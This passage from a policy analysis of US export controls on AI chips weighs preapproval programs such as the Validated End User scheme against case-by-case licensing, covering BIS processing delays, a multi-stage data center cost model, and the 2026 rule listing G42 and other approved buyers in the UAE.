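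The episode is a limited guide for AI chips. A chip plant needs a steady supply of parts and servicing, so BIS keeps considerable leverage over it after delivery, whereas an AI server can run for years without further exports.

### The general argument

Taken together, the critics' concerns support a general argument against standing approval:

1. BIS judges a buyer at one moment, but the buyer's owners, customers and conduct can change afterward.
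2. Once BIS has approved a buyer, officials no longer examine each sale beforehand, so they cannot refuse a suspicious one.
3. Withdrawing an approval costs a government more than refusing a license, because companies and allied governments will have made plans around it.
4. Approved buyers receive the largest quantities.

If all this is true, a mistake about a buyer will last longer under preapproval than under case-by-case licensing, and more chips will reach people who should not have them.

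The facts behind an approval can easily change, as they did when an American company sold the Dalian plant to a Korean one. That sale was harmless, but a buyer that starts breaking the rules is the least likely to report a change. Defenders of preapproval can reply that BIS keeps checking buyers after it approves them. In 2008 Commerce told GAO that it was reviewing every approved company twice a year, using public data, the company's own reports, intelligence and information from its enforcement staff. Once shipments began, it added a half-yearly review of export records. Licensing does not provide continuous vetting either, since a license can cover deliveries over four years. This reply holds only if BIS does its reviews diligently.

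Under the VEU rules, all the departments on the review committee must agree to approve a buyer, but a majority can remove one. Defenders can point out that this makes approval harder than removal. The committee is similarly cautious with the Entity List, where a majority can add a company but only a unanimous vote can remove it, as BIS explains in *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024). A critic would answer that a single department, such as Defense, can block a doubtful buyer before approval but needs other departments' votes to remove it afterward. Under licensing, that department can object to every application and appeal as far as the President.

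It is less clear how much information the government loses under preapproval. Commerce told GAO that it used sellers' export records to monitor approved companies. But a chip shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to a data center in Asia may leave no US export record, so this safeguard is weaker for AI chips than it was for American machine tools.

Preapproval can also give officials information that a license would not, as the AI Diffusion Rule's reporting terms would have. Rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* praised BIS for the rule's location checks on National VEU companies, but found a larger gap in the license exception for buyers without VEU status. Abolishing preapproval would have left that exception in place and made the chips harder to track.

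**The difficulty of withdrawal.** BIS revoked the chip plants' approvals even though the plants belonged to companies from two friendly places. But it gave four months' notice and promised to keep the plants supplied, which suggests it could not simply have cut them off. Much of that difficulty would probably exist under licensing too, because a government that has licensed a large plant for years also faces pressure to keep it running. Neither system gets back what a buyer already has. FDD noted that the May 2026 guidance let firms keep operating chips they had already bought, although the sales had required licenses.

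**The size of a mistake.** This seems to me the strongest premise, and a simple model shows what it depends on. Suppose a dishonest company wants 300,000 chips over five years, in 30 orders of 10,000, and sends them all to China. Under licensing, each order gives officials a fresh chance *q* of discovering the scheme and stopping all further sales. The expected number of orders that get through is

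(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)² + … + (1 − *q*)³⁰

| Chance that each license review discovers the scheme | Chips expected to get through |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10,000 |
| 10% | 86,000 |
| 1% | 258,000 |

Under a preapproval that nobody revisits, the company would get all 300,000 chips. If officials reviewed it every six months, with a 10% chance of discovery each time, about 195,000 would get through. To do as well as licensing with a 10% chance of discovery per order, each review would need roughly a one-in-three chance. That is possible, because a reviewer with an inventory, delivery records and access to the building has more evidence than one reading an application.

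The model overstates the benefit of licensing because it treats every review as independent. In practice, an official who believed a front company's paperwork the first time will probably believe it again. BIS could also cover several of the orders with one license, which would reduce the number of reviews. Gilman reported that BIS denied only 1.2% of license applications. This rate doesn't measure *q*, since most applicants are presumably honest and some may withdraw when they expect a refusal. But ending preapproval would move its buyers into a system that rarely denies a license, and the case for doing so depends on that system catching the few buyers it should refuse.

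## The case for preapproval: speed, certainty and security terms set in advance

Defenders of preapproval argue that if BIS reviewed every order, buyers would depend on a licensing process that has become slow and hard to predict, and some might look for other suppliers. With a standing approval, a buyer does most of its waiting once, before it orders, and accepts security requirements in exchange.

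### What BIS hoped to gain

BIS made this case when it created the Data Center VEU in 2024. BIS wrote that operators could use advanced chips in "highly trusted environments" even in some countries where it required a license, and that supplying them could bring significant benefits. In its press release *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), the agency explained that a data center would meet strict requirements "up front" and get "predictable exports" in return. Thea Kendler, who then oversaw licensing, had said in April 2024 that BIS wanted to let more exporters sell to credible foreign customers without applying first, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers*.

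Preapproval should get chips to trusted buyers sooner and let them plan projects they must finance years ahead. It should also leave BIS's few licensing officers more time for questionable buyers, and give foreign buyers less reason to consider Chinese chips.

The security duties, such as customer reporting and US inspections, are harder to credit to preapproval alone, because BIS can put conditions on licenses too. When it approved chips for G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia in November 2025, it made the sales depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). Preapproval mostly adds bargaining power. Operators will accept outside assessors and inspections if preapproved status is worth much more to them than an ordinary license, as it is when licenses are slow or scarce. If BIS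 decided every application within 30 days, few operators would volunteer for extra duties, so fixing the licensing system would weaken the incentive for preapproval. BIS could instead attach the same duties to every large license, but it would then need officers to write and monitor those conditions.

Companies and foreign governments have complained about restrictions on chip exports, but in 2025 they mostly objected to the AI Diffusion Rule. According to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, Nvidia and AMD argued that the rule could push some countries to buy from China. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate hearing that the rule signaled to 120 nations that they "couldn't necessarily count on us" for AI. The European Commission objected that the rule treated some countries as second-tier partners, and said that EU members should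 be able to buy advanced chips without limits. Yet the rule contained the most detailed preapproval program BIS ever wrote, and its opponents mainly wanted fewer buyers to need permission. Their complaints are good evidence that restrictions cost them business, but weaker evidence that preapproval is the right answer.

### How long licenses take

In fiscal 2023 BIS processed 37,943 applications in an average of 38 days. The average rose to 60 days in 2024 and 62 days in 2025, when BIS processed about 30,500 applications, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. BIS noted that 62 days is well within the 90-day limit.

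Exporters describe much longer waits. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed 31 technology exporters between January and March 2026 for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business with China, surveyed 31 firms in July 2026, and Zheng (2026) reported the results in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*. The Semiconductor Industry Association also collected figures from its members, which Bloomberg published in an article carried by Transport Topics as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

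| Source | What it covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| BIS, fiscal 2023 | All processed applications | Average of 38 days |
| BIS, 2024 | All processed applications | Average of 60 days |
| BIS, 2025 | All processed applications | Average of 62 days |
| Semiconductor Industry Association, first half of 2025 | Chip exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain | Average of 76 days |
| CSIS, early 2026 | Mostly large semiconductor firms | 56% reported averages above 180 days |
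| US-China Business Council, July 2026 | Firms trading with China | 31% had applications pending for one to two years |

Part of the gap is due to who answered the survey. CSIS distributed it through trade associations and warned that firms with bad experiences were more likely to respond. The allied figure may also come from unusually hard cases. A person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that chips going to allies need a license only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist.

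The official average also counts only applications that BIS has finished with, so it can understate delays. Suppose BIS receives 1,000 applications, decides 900 of them in 40 days each, and leaves the other 100 undecided for 300 days. The reported average would be 40 days. Including the undecided applications would raise it to at least 66, and the companies still waiting would describe a broken system. Something like this may have happened. Several firms told CSIS that applications for China seemed to stop at the final stage while officials waited for policy guidance.

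In January, two Gibson Dunn lawyers made the more dramatic claim that processing times had reached their highest level in more than 30 years (Timura and Toussaint, 2026, *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*). They cited an August 2025 Reuters story, available as Marine Link's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025), in which one unnamed US official called the backlog of applications the lengthiest in more than three decades. The claim may be true, but the published evidence for it is one anonymous remark about the backlog rather than processing times, and neither article gives figures for the earlier decades.

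BIS also processed roughly 25% fewer licenses in 2025, two people familiar with the data told Bloomberg, while another source said applications fell by 15%. If both figures are right, the fall in applications accounts for more than half of the drop in processing. But slow licensing may have discouraged applications, since several firms told CSIS they had given up on some sales because the wait was too unpredictable.

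The Semiconductor Industry Association complained to the Commerce Department about billions of dollars of delayed exports, which it said "undermine U.S. competitiveness and run counter to the administration's goals". Ron Kirk, a former US trade representative, made a similar point in Export Compliance Daily's *US Export Licensing Has 'Almost Become Stagnant,' Former Official Says* (2025). In the CSIS survey, 54% of firms reported losing business because of the delays. Among those that gave a dollar figure, 76% had more than $10 million of exports on hold.

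### A data center built in four stages

Suppose a cloud company builds a data center in Malaysia with four halls of 10,000 H200s each, opening one hall every six months. It can't settle on the customers and chips for each hall until three months before the hall opens, so it applies for a license then. If each chip rented for $2 an hour around the clock, a full hall would earn about $14.6 million a month.

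| Arrangement | Months late (halls 1, 2, 3, 4) | Revenue postponed |
|---|---|---|
| License for each hall, 2-month reviews | 0, 0, 0, 0 | None |
| License for each hall, 6-month reviews | 3, 3, 3, 3 | $175 million |
| License for each hall, 10-month reviews | 7, 7, 7, 7 | $409 million |
| One license for all four halls, 6-month review | 3, 0, 0, 0 | $44 million |
| One license, then a second for a new chip model in halls 3 and 4, 6-month reviews | 3, 0, 3, 0 | $88 million |
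| Preapproval, 6-month vetting | 3, 0, 0, 0 | $44 million |

The company would eventually earn much of the postponed revenue, but in the meantime it would have to pay interest and running costs on an empty hall. It might also lose customers who had signed up for an opening date.

Preapproval has no advantage here over a single license for the whole project, which BIS can issue because a license can cover four years of deliveries. Preapproval is better when the company changes its plans, because a new chip model or a bigger hall would require a new license, while the Data Center VEU would cover the change if BIS's letter already listed the equipment. This matters because the best chip to buy can change between building the first hall and the last.

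The example also shows that an unpredictable review does more damage than a long one. If every review took six months, the company could apply six months ahead and open each hall on time, although it would have to choose its chips and customers earlier. It can't do this if a review could take anywhere from one month to ten. Lenders also have to decide whether to finance the fourth hall before anyone knows whether it will have chips. Only 30% of the companies in Zheng's survey thought BIS mostly followed its own procedures and timelines, and 85% of those in the CSIS survey now allow for licensing delays when they plan sales.

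Some licensing delays don't hold up a project because they overlap with construction. Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales* reported in October 2025 that G42 was still building the foundations for the first phase of Stargate UAE, a huge data center project due to deliver its first 200 megawatts in 2026. The licenses for Nvidia chips had come months later than the companies wanted, but the article forecast that the project would stay on schedule.

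### How much of the delay comes from licensing itself

BIS reviewed applications case by case in 2023 and took 38 days on average, which is the best evidence against blaming that method for delays. Britain also reviews individual applications. Its government's *Strategic export controls commentary* for early 2026 reports that officials closed 66% of individual license applications in their newer computer system within 20 working days and 92% within 60 (about 12 weeks). The comparison is rough because Britain handles about a third as many applications as BIS and probably a different mix of goods. Still, it's hard to argue that reviewing each transaction must take half a year.

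Most of the rise in the official average came before the changes of 2025. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, blamed BIS's current leaders for the slowdown, comparing the average of 62 days in 2025 with 38 days in 2023. Zheng made the same comparison. Both left out 2024, when the average had already reached 60 days under the previous administration.

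Understaffing probably explains some of that earlier rise. GAO reported in June 2025 that Export Administration, the part of BIS that handles licensing, had 217 positions in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024. The number of applications it processed grew by 53% from 2013 to 2023. That works out to about 114 applications per position in 2013 and 174 in 2023. Poor information-sharing adds to the work. Officials in other departments told GAO that they sometimes recommended denying an application just to trigger the dispute process, which would give them information about the buyer that they couldn't easily get otherwise.

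Bloomberg found that almost a fifth of Export Administration's staff have since left, including at least 15 licensing officers. If BIS had replaced none of them, about 175 people would remain, and the 30,500 applications of 2025 would come to 174 per person, the same as in 2023. The comparison is crude, because some of the staff left in 2026 and BIS did hire some people, but it suggests that BIS processed fewer applications largely because it had fewer staff.

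Political appointees caused a different kind of delay. In February 2025 BIS put many new applications on hold while its acting head, James Rockas, reviewed them. Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* reported that BIS had resumed work on some of them by the end of the month, but that lawyers believed it was still holding the sensitive ones. Bloomberg reported that the pause lasted for months. Jeffrey Kessler, who took over that March, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license, according to Bloomberg's sources, whereas earlier under secretaries had rarely weighed in on individual ones. William Reinsch, who once ran BIS, complained in CSIS's *Management Matters* that the only reliable way to get a decision was for a senior executive to meet Kessler in person. But the person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg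 that tighter control from the top had not caused a backlog.

The 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 also slowed reviews. If it had stopped them completely, and applications normally took 60 days and arrived at a steady rate, it would have added about ten days to the year's average. The shutdown can't account for applications that have waited for a year. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* blamed turnover as well as the shutdown for the delays.

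Some of the slowdown results from policy. BIS boasts of having ended the "rubber-stamping" of applications, and says it granted only 16 new licenses for companies on the Entity List in the last three quarters of 2025, compared with more than 2,100 under the Biden administration. A preapproval program that excluded these companies wouldn't help exporters whose applications are stuck for this reason.

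The Gulf licenses are the clearest case of politics causing a delay. President Trump announced an AI agreement with the UAE in May 2025, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would not approve Nvidia's licenses until the Emiratis had finalized investments in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report*. Arabian Business reported that the licenses came in October, after nearly five months. The first were for American customers such as Oracle, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). Semafor's *Microsoft ships Nvidia chips to UAE after US approval* (2025) reported Microsoft's clearance in early November, and G42's followed later that month. An official who wanted the investments could have held up a preapproval just as easily.

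Defenders of preapproval can fairly reply that buyers have to use the licensing system as it is, exposed to shutdowns, resignations and bargaining over investments. Every new application gives officials another chance to delay a project, while a company with standing approval can keep receiving chips through a shutdown. This seems right, but preapproval has proved just as vulnerable at the start and the end. BIS abolished the Data Center VEU without publicly approving anyone, so nobody knows how long its vetting would have taken.

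The UAE's new arrangement has similar problems. BIS listed some recipients in July 2026, but any other private company there has to request an advisory opinion through a process that BIS had not yet defined, according to National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE*. Even G42's listing was valid for only 270 days, after which it would have to qualify as a US company or apply, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. An ordinary four-year license would give a lender more certainty.

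### Whether preapproval would free officers for risky cases

Removing a license requirement cuts paperwork. BIS eased defense-related requirements for Australia and Britain in 2024, and in the first three months of 2025 applications for those countries were about 50% lower than a year earlier, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing Impact of Reduced Licensing Requirements for Australia, UK, Official Says* (2025). Some of that drop may reflect exporters holding back during the pause. There is no public evidence that officers spent the time saved on riskier applications.

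Preapproval would remove very few AI chip applications from BIS's workload. BIS expected ten applications for the Data Center VEU. If each of those operators would otherwise have needed ten licenses a year, preapproval would have removed 100 applications out of about 30,500. The argument is stronger when it rests on expertise, because orders for large data centers are among the hardest to review and few people can review them. Two former officials told Export Compliance Daily that BIS was already "one employee deep" in many technology areas, and firms complained to CSIS that BIS lacked staff who understood semiconductors. Sparing a specialist 100 difficult reviews could matter, although vetting and monitoring the data centers would take some of the same person's time.

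BIS probably needs such people more now, because the license requirements it added for five countries in November 2026 will subject more data center orders to individual review. Holland & Knight notes an exception for certain US-related parties.

Critics of preapproval would rather give BIS the staff to do those reviews quickly. CSIS recommended more licensing officers with technical knowledge, letting career staff decide routine cases, and publishing processing times. A bill in the U.S. Congress would make BIS report how many applications are on hold, along with the average and median processing times, counted from the day the exporter applies. The median would help show whether a minority of very slow cases was pulling up the average. These changes would be cheaper than building a new preapproval program and would help every exporter.

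The administration's budget request would do little to add licensing staff. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked Congress for 370 more enforcement positions but only 38 in Export Administration, and he described those 38 as specialists to support enforcement cases. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many people it needs. Unless Congress or BIS changes course, buyers would not get a fast, well-staffed licensing system if preapproval disappeared.

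### Whether refused buyers turn to China

In Zheng's survey, 73% of firms reported losing sales to Chinese competitors because of license delays, and 82% said that comparable products were available from non-American suppliers. These numbers are weak evidence. Probably only about eleven firms answered those questions, since every percentage in that part of the survey matches a whole number of elevenths (8 of 11 is 73% and 9 of 11 is 82%). The firms also sell many kinds of goods, mostly to customers in China. Khalid (2026), in *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing*, uses the survey to argue that licensing subsidizes Chinese suppliers, though he admits that readers should treat its numbers as "a complaint, not a neutral audit".

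The CSIS survey is a little more relevant because about two-thirds of its firms were in the semiconductor industry. Of the firms that answered, 88% said international competitors made comparable products, and China was the country they named most often. But the semiconductor industry includes older chips and manufacturing equipment, for which a buyer may have several good alternatives to an American supplier.

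The evidence so far suggests that buyers of the most advanced AI chips prefer to wait for American ones. Kessler confirmed in July 2026 that Chinese firms had bought some H200s, and FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) argued that even limited sales would help China close the quality gap between its chips and American ones. FDD favors tighter controls, so it has a reason to emphasize the gap. Still, if companies in China want Nvidia's chips, a data center operator in the Gulf that can choose between Chinese and American chips probably does too. The UAE kept pursuing Nvidia chips through almost five months of delay, but it had an agreement with Washington. A buyer who expected a refusal might have acted differently.

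The defenders' best example comes from chipmaking tools. By August 2026 Samsung and SK hynix, which had lost their VEU status, were both testing tools from the Chinese company Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment, according to a Japan Times report that Khalid cites. Although BIS had granted them annual licenses, they worried that Washington might cut off spare parts for the American machines in their Chinese plants. Neither had decided to use the Chinese tools on a large scale, but the uncertainty alone was enough to make two friendly companies look for Chinese suppliers.

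The example is also awkward for the defenders, because the companies lost their confidence when BIS revoked a preapproval. A data center operator that knows this history may want a second supplier whether it holds a license or a preapproval.

The case for preapproval also depends on how many chips China can spare. While Chinese chipmakers can't meet demand at home, each chip they sell to a foreign data center is one that a Chinese company or the Chinese military can't use. Losing a sale abroad would hurt American firms and help Chinese ones win customers, but in the short run it could also slow AI development inside China. If Chinese chipmakers had good chips left over, they could export them without that tradeoff, and buyers tired of waiting for Washington would have another supplier. Neither survey identifies a data center that gave up on an American license and bought Chinese AI chips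 instead.

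## The UAE's approved list and the case for strict monitoring in the Gulf

On the same day in November 2025, the Commerce Department licensed AI chip exports to G42, the main AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart. Eight months later BIS put G42 on a list of UAE buyers that need no license, while Humain still had to apply for one. There is no public sign that BIS ever approved a data center under the VEU program, so the UAE list is the first real trial of preapproval for AI chips.

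Some people who accept neither side's whole argument would sell the Gulf very large numbers of chips, but only if US officials could verify where the chips are and who uses them. The public text of the UAE rule contains almost no terms for verifying this, so much of the dispute is about what Washington should have demanded in return for preapproval.

### G42's Chinese partners

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president, controls G42. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican who then chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider G42 and its subsidiaries for the Entity List. According to the committee's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), G42 had relationships with the Chinese telecom company Huawei and the genomics company BGI.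 The committee also linked G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, to a network of Emirati and Chinese companies that it accused of supporting China's military.

The most serious allegation came out later. By October 2025 the Financial Times had reported that US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had passed technology to Huawei, and that China used it to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. According to Middle East Eye's summary, the technology included software to optimize the missiles' flight. The Financial Times relied on anonymous sources, and the transfer they described did not involve AI chips. But if the allegation is true, a company in a friendly country helped China build better weapons, which is close to what the chip controls are meant to prevent.

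G42 changed its behavior while Washington was still restricting its access to chips. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Cold War*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, the CIA sent a veteran officer to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to judge whether Tahnoon could be trusted. G42 then removed Huawei equipment, strengthened its compliance and relied less on Chinese technology. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company. The Jerusalem Post reported that the deal included a binding security framework that the US and UAE governments helped shape, and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

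It is unclear how completely G42 broke with China. The minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee cite reporting that the company may have moved its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm to obscure its ties. Still, the episode is fairly good evidence that the United States can get concessions from a Gulf buyer by withholding chips. It also weakens the argument, which The Jerusalem Post attributes to supporters of closer cooperation, that excluding the UAE would push it toward Beijing. When Washington withheld chips, G42 moved away from Chinese suppliers, although probably because it expected American chips in return.

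### The 2025 deals and licenses

When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced an AI campus with 5 gigawatts of data center capacity, beginning with 1 gigawatt. G42 would build it, and American companies would help operate it. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), only large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers would have access to the computing power, and the two countries would strengthen checks on customers. Arab Times cites a Reuters report that the UAE might import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year.

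The Emirati ambassador in Washington promised that Emirati organizations acquiring American technology would face regular audits, third-party validation and "active oversight" by both governments (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the United States would authorize data centers in the UAE only if they worked with U.S.-approved operators and cloud providers.

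American politicians disagreed about whether this was enough. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, said a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach could easily solve the problem of diversion, according to The National (2025). He said AI hardware was too big to smuggle like diamonds in a briefcase. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer feared that the deal could undermine AI development in the United States. John Moolenaar, Gallagher's Republican successor as committee chairman, called in The Cipher Brief for "scrutiny and verifiable guardrails".

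Sacks's point about size is reasonable when the concern is someone moving a rack of servers out of a guarded building. It doesn't apply to a Chinese company that rents the servers from abroad, and it applies to chips in transit only if someone tracks each delivery.

Supervision arrangements developed slowly. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) promised a joint working group within 30 days. The group first met on March 26, 2026, ten months later, according to The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026).

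By then BIS had issued the November licenses, which allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The department made both approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements but did not publish them, and it wrote that BIS was still "engaging with the companies" about them. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, urged the department to publish the requirements, partly so that other Gulf buyers would know what to expect.

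These quantities were modest compared with the companies' ambitions. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had spoken of 600,000 over three years. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that 35,000 chips would fill a data center of about 100 megawatts. At that ratio, the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus would hold about 350,000 chips, and the full 5 gigawatts about 1.75 million. A single company that owned the whole first gigawatt would exceed the cap of about 316,500 H200s that the AI Diffusion Rule set for a National VEU company in 2027, even before counting the higher performance of the newer chips.

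### What the July 2026 rule allows

On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE out of two country groups associated with chemical, biological and missile proliferation (D:3 and D:4) and into Country Group A:5, which consists mostly of close American allies. BIS published the details four days later in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

The UAE's new status has a limited effect on AI chip exports. BIS's general license requirement for advanced chips applies only to certain country groups, including D:4, so leaving D:4 would normally have freed the UAE from it. But BIS wrote a separate requirement for the UAE that exempts recipients on a new list. Lawyers at Latham & Watkins therefore advise that the upgrade "does not by itself free up AI chip exports".

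The recipients on the list are Approved Entities. They fall into three groups:

- **UAE government agencies**, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces. State-owned companies and government contractors do not qualify unless BIS lists them separately.
- **G42 and Core42**, G42's cloud business.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries:** Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

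Every entity on the approved list may receive advanced computing items without a license, in any quantity. The government agencies and American companies on the list, but not G42 and Core42, may also use License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers some military items, satellites and equipment such as thermal imaging cameras. STA's conditions and recordkeeping requirements don't apply to the chips. BIS no longer requires a license to export chips to these buyers, so they have no license conditions to obey.

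Including the armed forces departs from General VEU, which limited buyers in China to civil uses. BIS did not explain why the UAE's military needs AI chips, although it described the country as a defense partner that had helped the United States in its war against Iran.

### Who must be on the list

The exemption applies if "the ultimate consignee and all end users" are Approved Entities. The ultimate consignee is the party that finally receives the goods abroad, and the end users are those who use them. Purchasers and intermediate consignees, such as distributors and freight companies, do not need to be on the list. BIS states this explicitly for STA, and the chip exemption likewise names only the ultimate consignee and the end users.

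BIS gave no reason, but there is an obvious practical one. A large order may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and several shippers, and these can change from one delivery to the next. If BIS had to list them all, each change would cause a delay, and approved buyers would lose much of the benefit of preapproval. The drawback is that BIS vets the destination but leaves the route to the seller, even though diversion by a dishonest middleman is one of the simplest ways for chips to go missing.

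The following table applies the rule to an order of 10,000 H200s that raises no separate concern about end use or Chinese ownership.

| Recipient and use in the UAE | Does the seller need a license? |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's UAE subsidiary, in its own data center | No |
| The Ministry of Defense | No |
| G42, buying through an unlisted Dubai distributor | No, since the distributor is only an intermediary |
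| The same distributor, keeping the chips in stock for future customers | Yes |
| The state oil company | Yes, unless BIS lists it |
| G42, if a private hospital will install 2,000 of the chips in its own server room | Yes, since the hospital is an unlisted end user |
| G42, if a private bank will rent computing time on the chips | Probably not, since the bank receives no chips |
| G42, on April 7, 2027, if BIS has not extended its approval | Yes |

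The row about the bank follows from BIS's earlier advice that renting out computing power is not an export to the customer. Under that reading, the list controls who holds the chips but not who uses them over the internet.

The EAR's end-use and end-user restrictions still apply, so a seller who knows that Chinese military intelligence will use the chips needs a license even if G42 is the buyer. The November 2026 rule on remote access adds scrutiny of third-party data centers abroad, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. If its threshold also applies to sales to Approved Entities, a supplier would need a license once it knew that G42 would provide Chinese companies with the computing power of more than about 750 H200s. In July the Just Security analysts warned that China would gain remote access to Emirati data centers because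 the limits on it were in licenses that no longer applied. The November rule may have closed part of that gap, but it depends on what the supplier knows, and the UAE rule doesn't require G42 to tell its suppliers who its customers are.

### How other companies can join

A company in the UAE that wants to be on the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion, as VEU applicants did. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to notify the company. BIS says it will weigh national security and foreign policy interests case by case, including the applicant's compliance record.

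This is much faster than ordinary licensing, but fewer officials take part in the decision. The rule does not mention the Defense and Energy Departments, either of which could block a buyer under VEU. Under this rule, the Commerce Secretary can approve a buyer after consulting two officials who have no veto. A standing approval for hundreds of thousands of chips could therefore receive less interagency review than a license for a few hundred. Unlike the Data Center VEU, the rule also does not specify what security plans or customer lists an applicant must provide.

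MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment company, is not on the list and still needs licenses. But BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers going to the UAE. BIS gave this one sentence in the rule and did not explain why it singled out the company. MGX can expect approval, while BIS still sees each application and can attach conditions. In principle that is a sensible compromise between preapproval and case-by-case licensing, provided officials can still refuse a bad application.

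### What it means for G42 to become a "U.S. company"

BIS's approval of G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless the agency gives notice otherwise. In its introduction to the rule, BIS said the two companies would have to apply for renewal if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date.

BIS did not define the term. Export control specialists interviewed for EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) said they had never seen such language and didn't know how G42 could satisfy it. G42 might have to sell a majority stake to Americans, put its sensitive business under a separate American-controlled board, or only incorporate in an American state. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become mostly American-owned, according to people cited in *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by the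 Hindustan Times. In November, G42 told EnterpriseAM only that it had substantial American ties and continually assessed its options.

An address in Delaware would leave Tahnoon in control and do little for security. Majority American ownership would give US authorities more power over the people running the company, though the servers would stay in Abu Dhabi and the customers might be the same. The chips would still need to be checked in either case. The note attached to the list also has a gap. It makes the approval expire unless BIS acts, with no exception for a company that has become American, so G42 would apparently still depend on a notice from BIS.

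The expiry date gives Washington some leverage, since G42 has a strong reason to avoid trouble until April 2027, but it also gives the company a reason to buy early. The rule does not limit what G42 may order in its first 270 days or require it to give up those chips if its approval lapses. In practice, space and electricity limit how many it can use. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the campus's first 500 megawatts are expected in 2026, enough for about 175,000 chips at the ratio above, or five times what the November license allowed G42 to buy.

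### The critics' case

Senator Elizabeth Warren set out the main objections in an August 2026 letter to Lutnick (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Citing Politico, she wrote that Commerce Department staff had warned that China might get the technology, and that the administration had overruled career officials to upgrade the UAE. Her letter does not describe the staff's evidence, so it does not show how strong their case was. She also pointed out that, unlike every other country in A:5, the UAE belongs to none of the four international groups whose members coordinate export controls, and that it has long been a transshipment hub for goods going to China and the Middle East.

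The point about the international groups is a stronger objection to the country upgrade than to the chip list, because membership suggests that a government has the laws and officials to police its trade. BIS kept a license requirement for most Emirati buyers, so access to chips depends more on whether the listed companies can protect them. The UAE's history as a transshipment hub matters for both the upgrade and the list, especially since distributors and shippers need no approval.

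In a letter to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026), Representatives Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, both Democrats, asked what the UAE had changed in its policies toward China to justify the decision. They also requested the legal analyses, intelligence assessments and any agreements with the UAE. The governments may have agreed on inspections or customer checks in an unreleased document, so the public rule may not be the whole arrangement.

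The Just Security analysis argues that Washington gave away valuable control over computing power and got little in return. It found no visible new commitments on security or on the UAE's relations with China and Russia. Some of its language goes too far. For example, the list covers deliveries to the UAE, so it does not itself allow G42 to fill data centers abroad. But the analysis's central comparison is fair. Before July, the government could impose conditions on each license for G42. The new rule gives up that opportunity for chips without adding similar conditions.

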